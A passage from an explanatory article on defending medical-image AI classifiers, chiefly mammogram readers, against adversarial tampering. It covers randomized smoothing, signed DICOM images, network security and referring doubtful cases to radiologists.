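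The calculation is also slow because the program can only estimate *p* by counting. To be 99.9% confident that *p* is at least 0.99, it needs 688 noisy copies, even if all of them agree. A slide with 34,000 tiles would take more than 23 million runs of the network.

A guarantee of this kind ensures that the answer will not change, so it doesn't help if the original answer was wrong. It also doesn't cover a painted tumour or a visible patch, since both change the image by much more than *R*. *Certification of Deep Learning Models for Medical Image Segmentation* (2023) applied smoothing to programs that outline structures in medical images. None of the breast cancer defences described here has such a guarantee.

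### Protecting the image file

A digital signature could stop many of these attacks without any change to the classifier. The X-ray machine would compute a hash, a short fingerprint of the finished image, and sign it with a secret key stored inside the machine. Anyone with the matching public key could check the signature. Changing even one pixel by one grey level changes the hash, so the check would fail. The DICOM standard already supports attaching signatures to images.

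This would detect tampering by the Raspberry Pi hidden under the floor and later changes in the archive. It would also detect a forged tumour, which a more robust classifier can't do. It could stop a clinic from perturbing its own mammograms before sending them to an insurer, provided the clinic can't access the key.

Compressing, cropping or converting a signed image also changes its hash, so each program that legitimately alters the image would have to sign its own version, or the hospital would have to keep the signed original and redo the processing from it. Old machines can't sign images at all. A signature also doesn't help against a patterned sticker on a camera lens, because the camera would sign the altered picture, or against an intruder who controls the machine before it signs.

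Passwords and encrypted connections would block the easier attacks, such as those through the thousands of image servers that accept anonymous connections. A hospital could also detect tampering on the AI server by comparing the hash of the file that reached the AI program with the hash of the archive's copy.

Bortsova and colleagues found that keeping the model private weakens transferred attacks but doesn't stop them. Minagi and colleagues, cited by Joel and colleagues, fooled medical classifiers with perturbations made from non-medical images. Hiding patients' images is therefore not enough to protect a classifier that started from public weights.

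### Sending doubtful cases to a person

A radiologist reads a perturbed mammogram much as before, so a clinic can limit the damage by referring cases to radiologists when the program seems unstable. Randomised smoothing offers a natural way to identify these cases. *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing* (2021) describes a version in which the program gives no answer when the vote among noisy copies of the image is too close.

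False alarms could add considerable work. If the noise test wrongly flagged 3% of clean mammogram images, and the four images of an exam behaved independently, it would flag about 1,150 of every 10,000 clean exams, which is close to the 1,100 women a typical screening programme recalls. In a clinic where radiologists already read every exam, a flag would add much less work, since they would only have to disregard the program's answer.

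An adaptive attacker can make a wrong answer look steady, so the clinic should also send human readers a random sample of the cases that the program treats as easy. These readers should assess each case before seeing the program's answer, to reduce automation bias.
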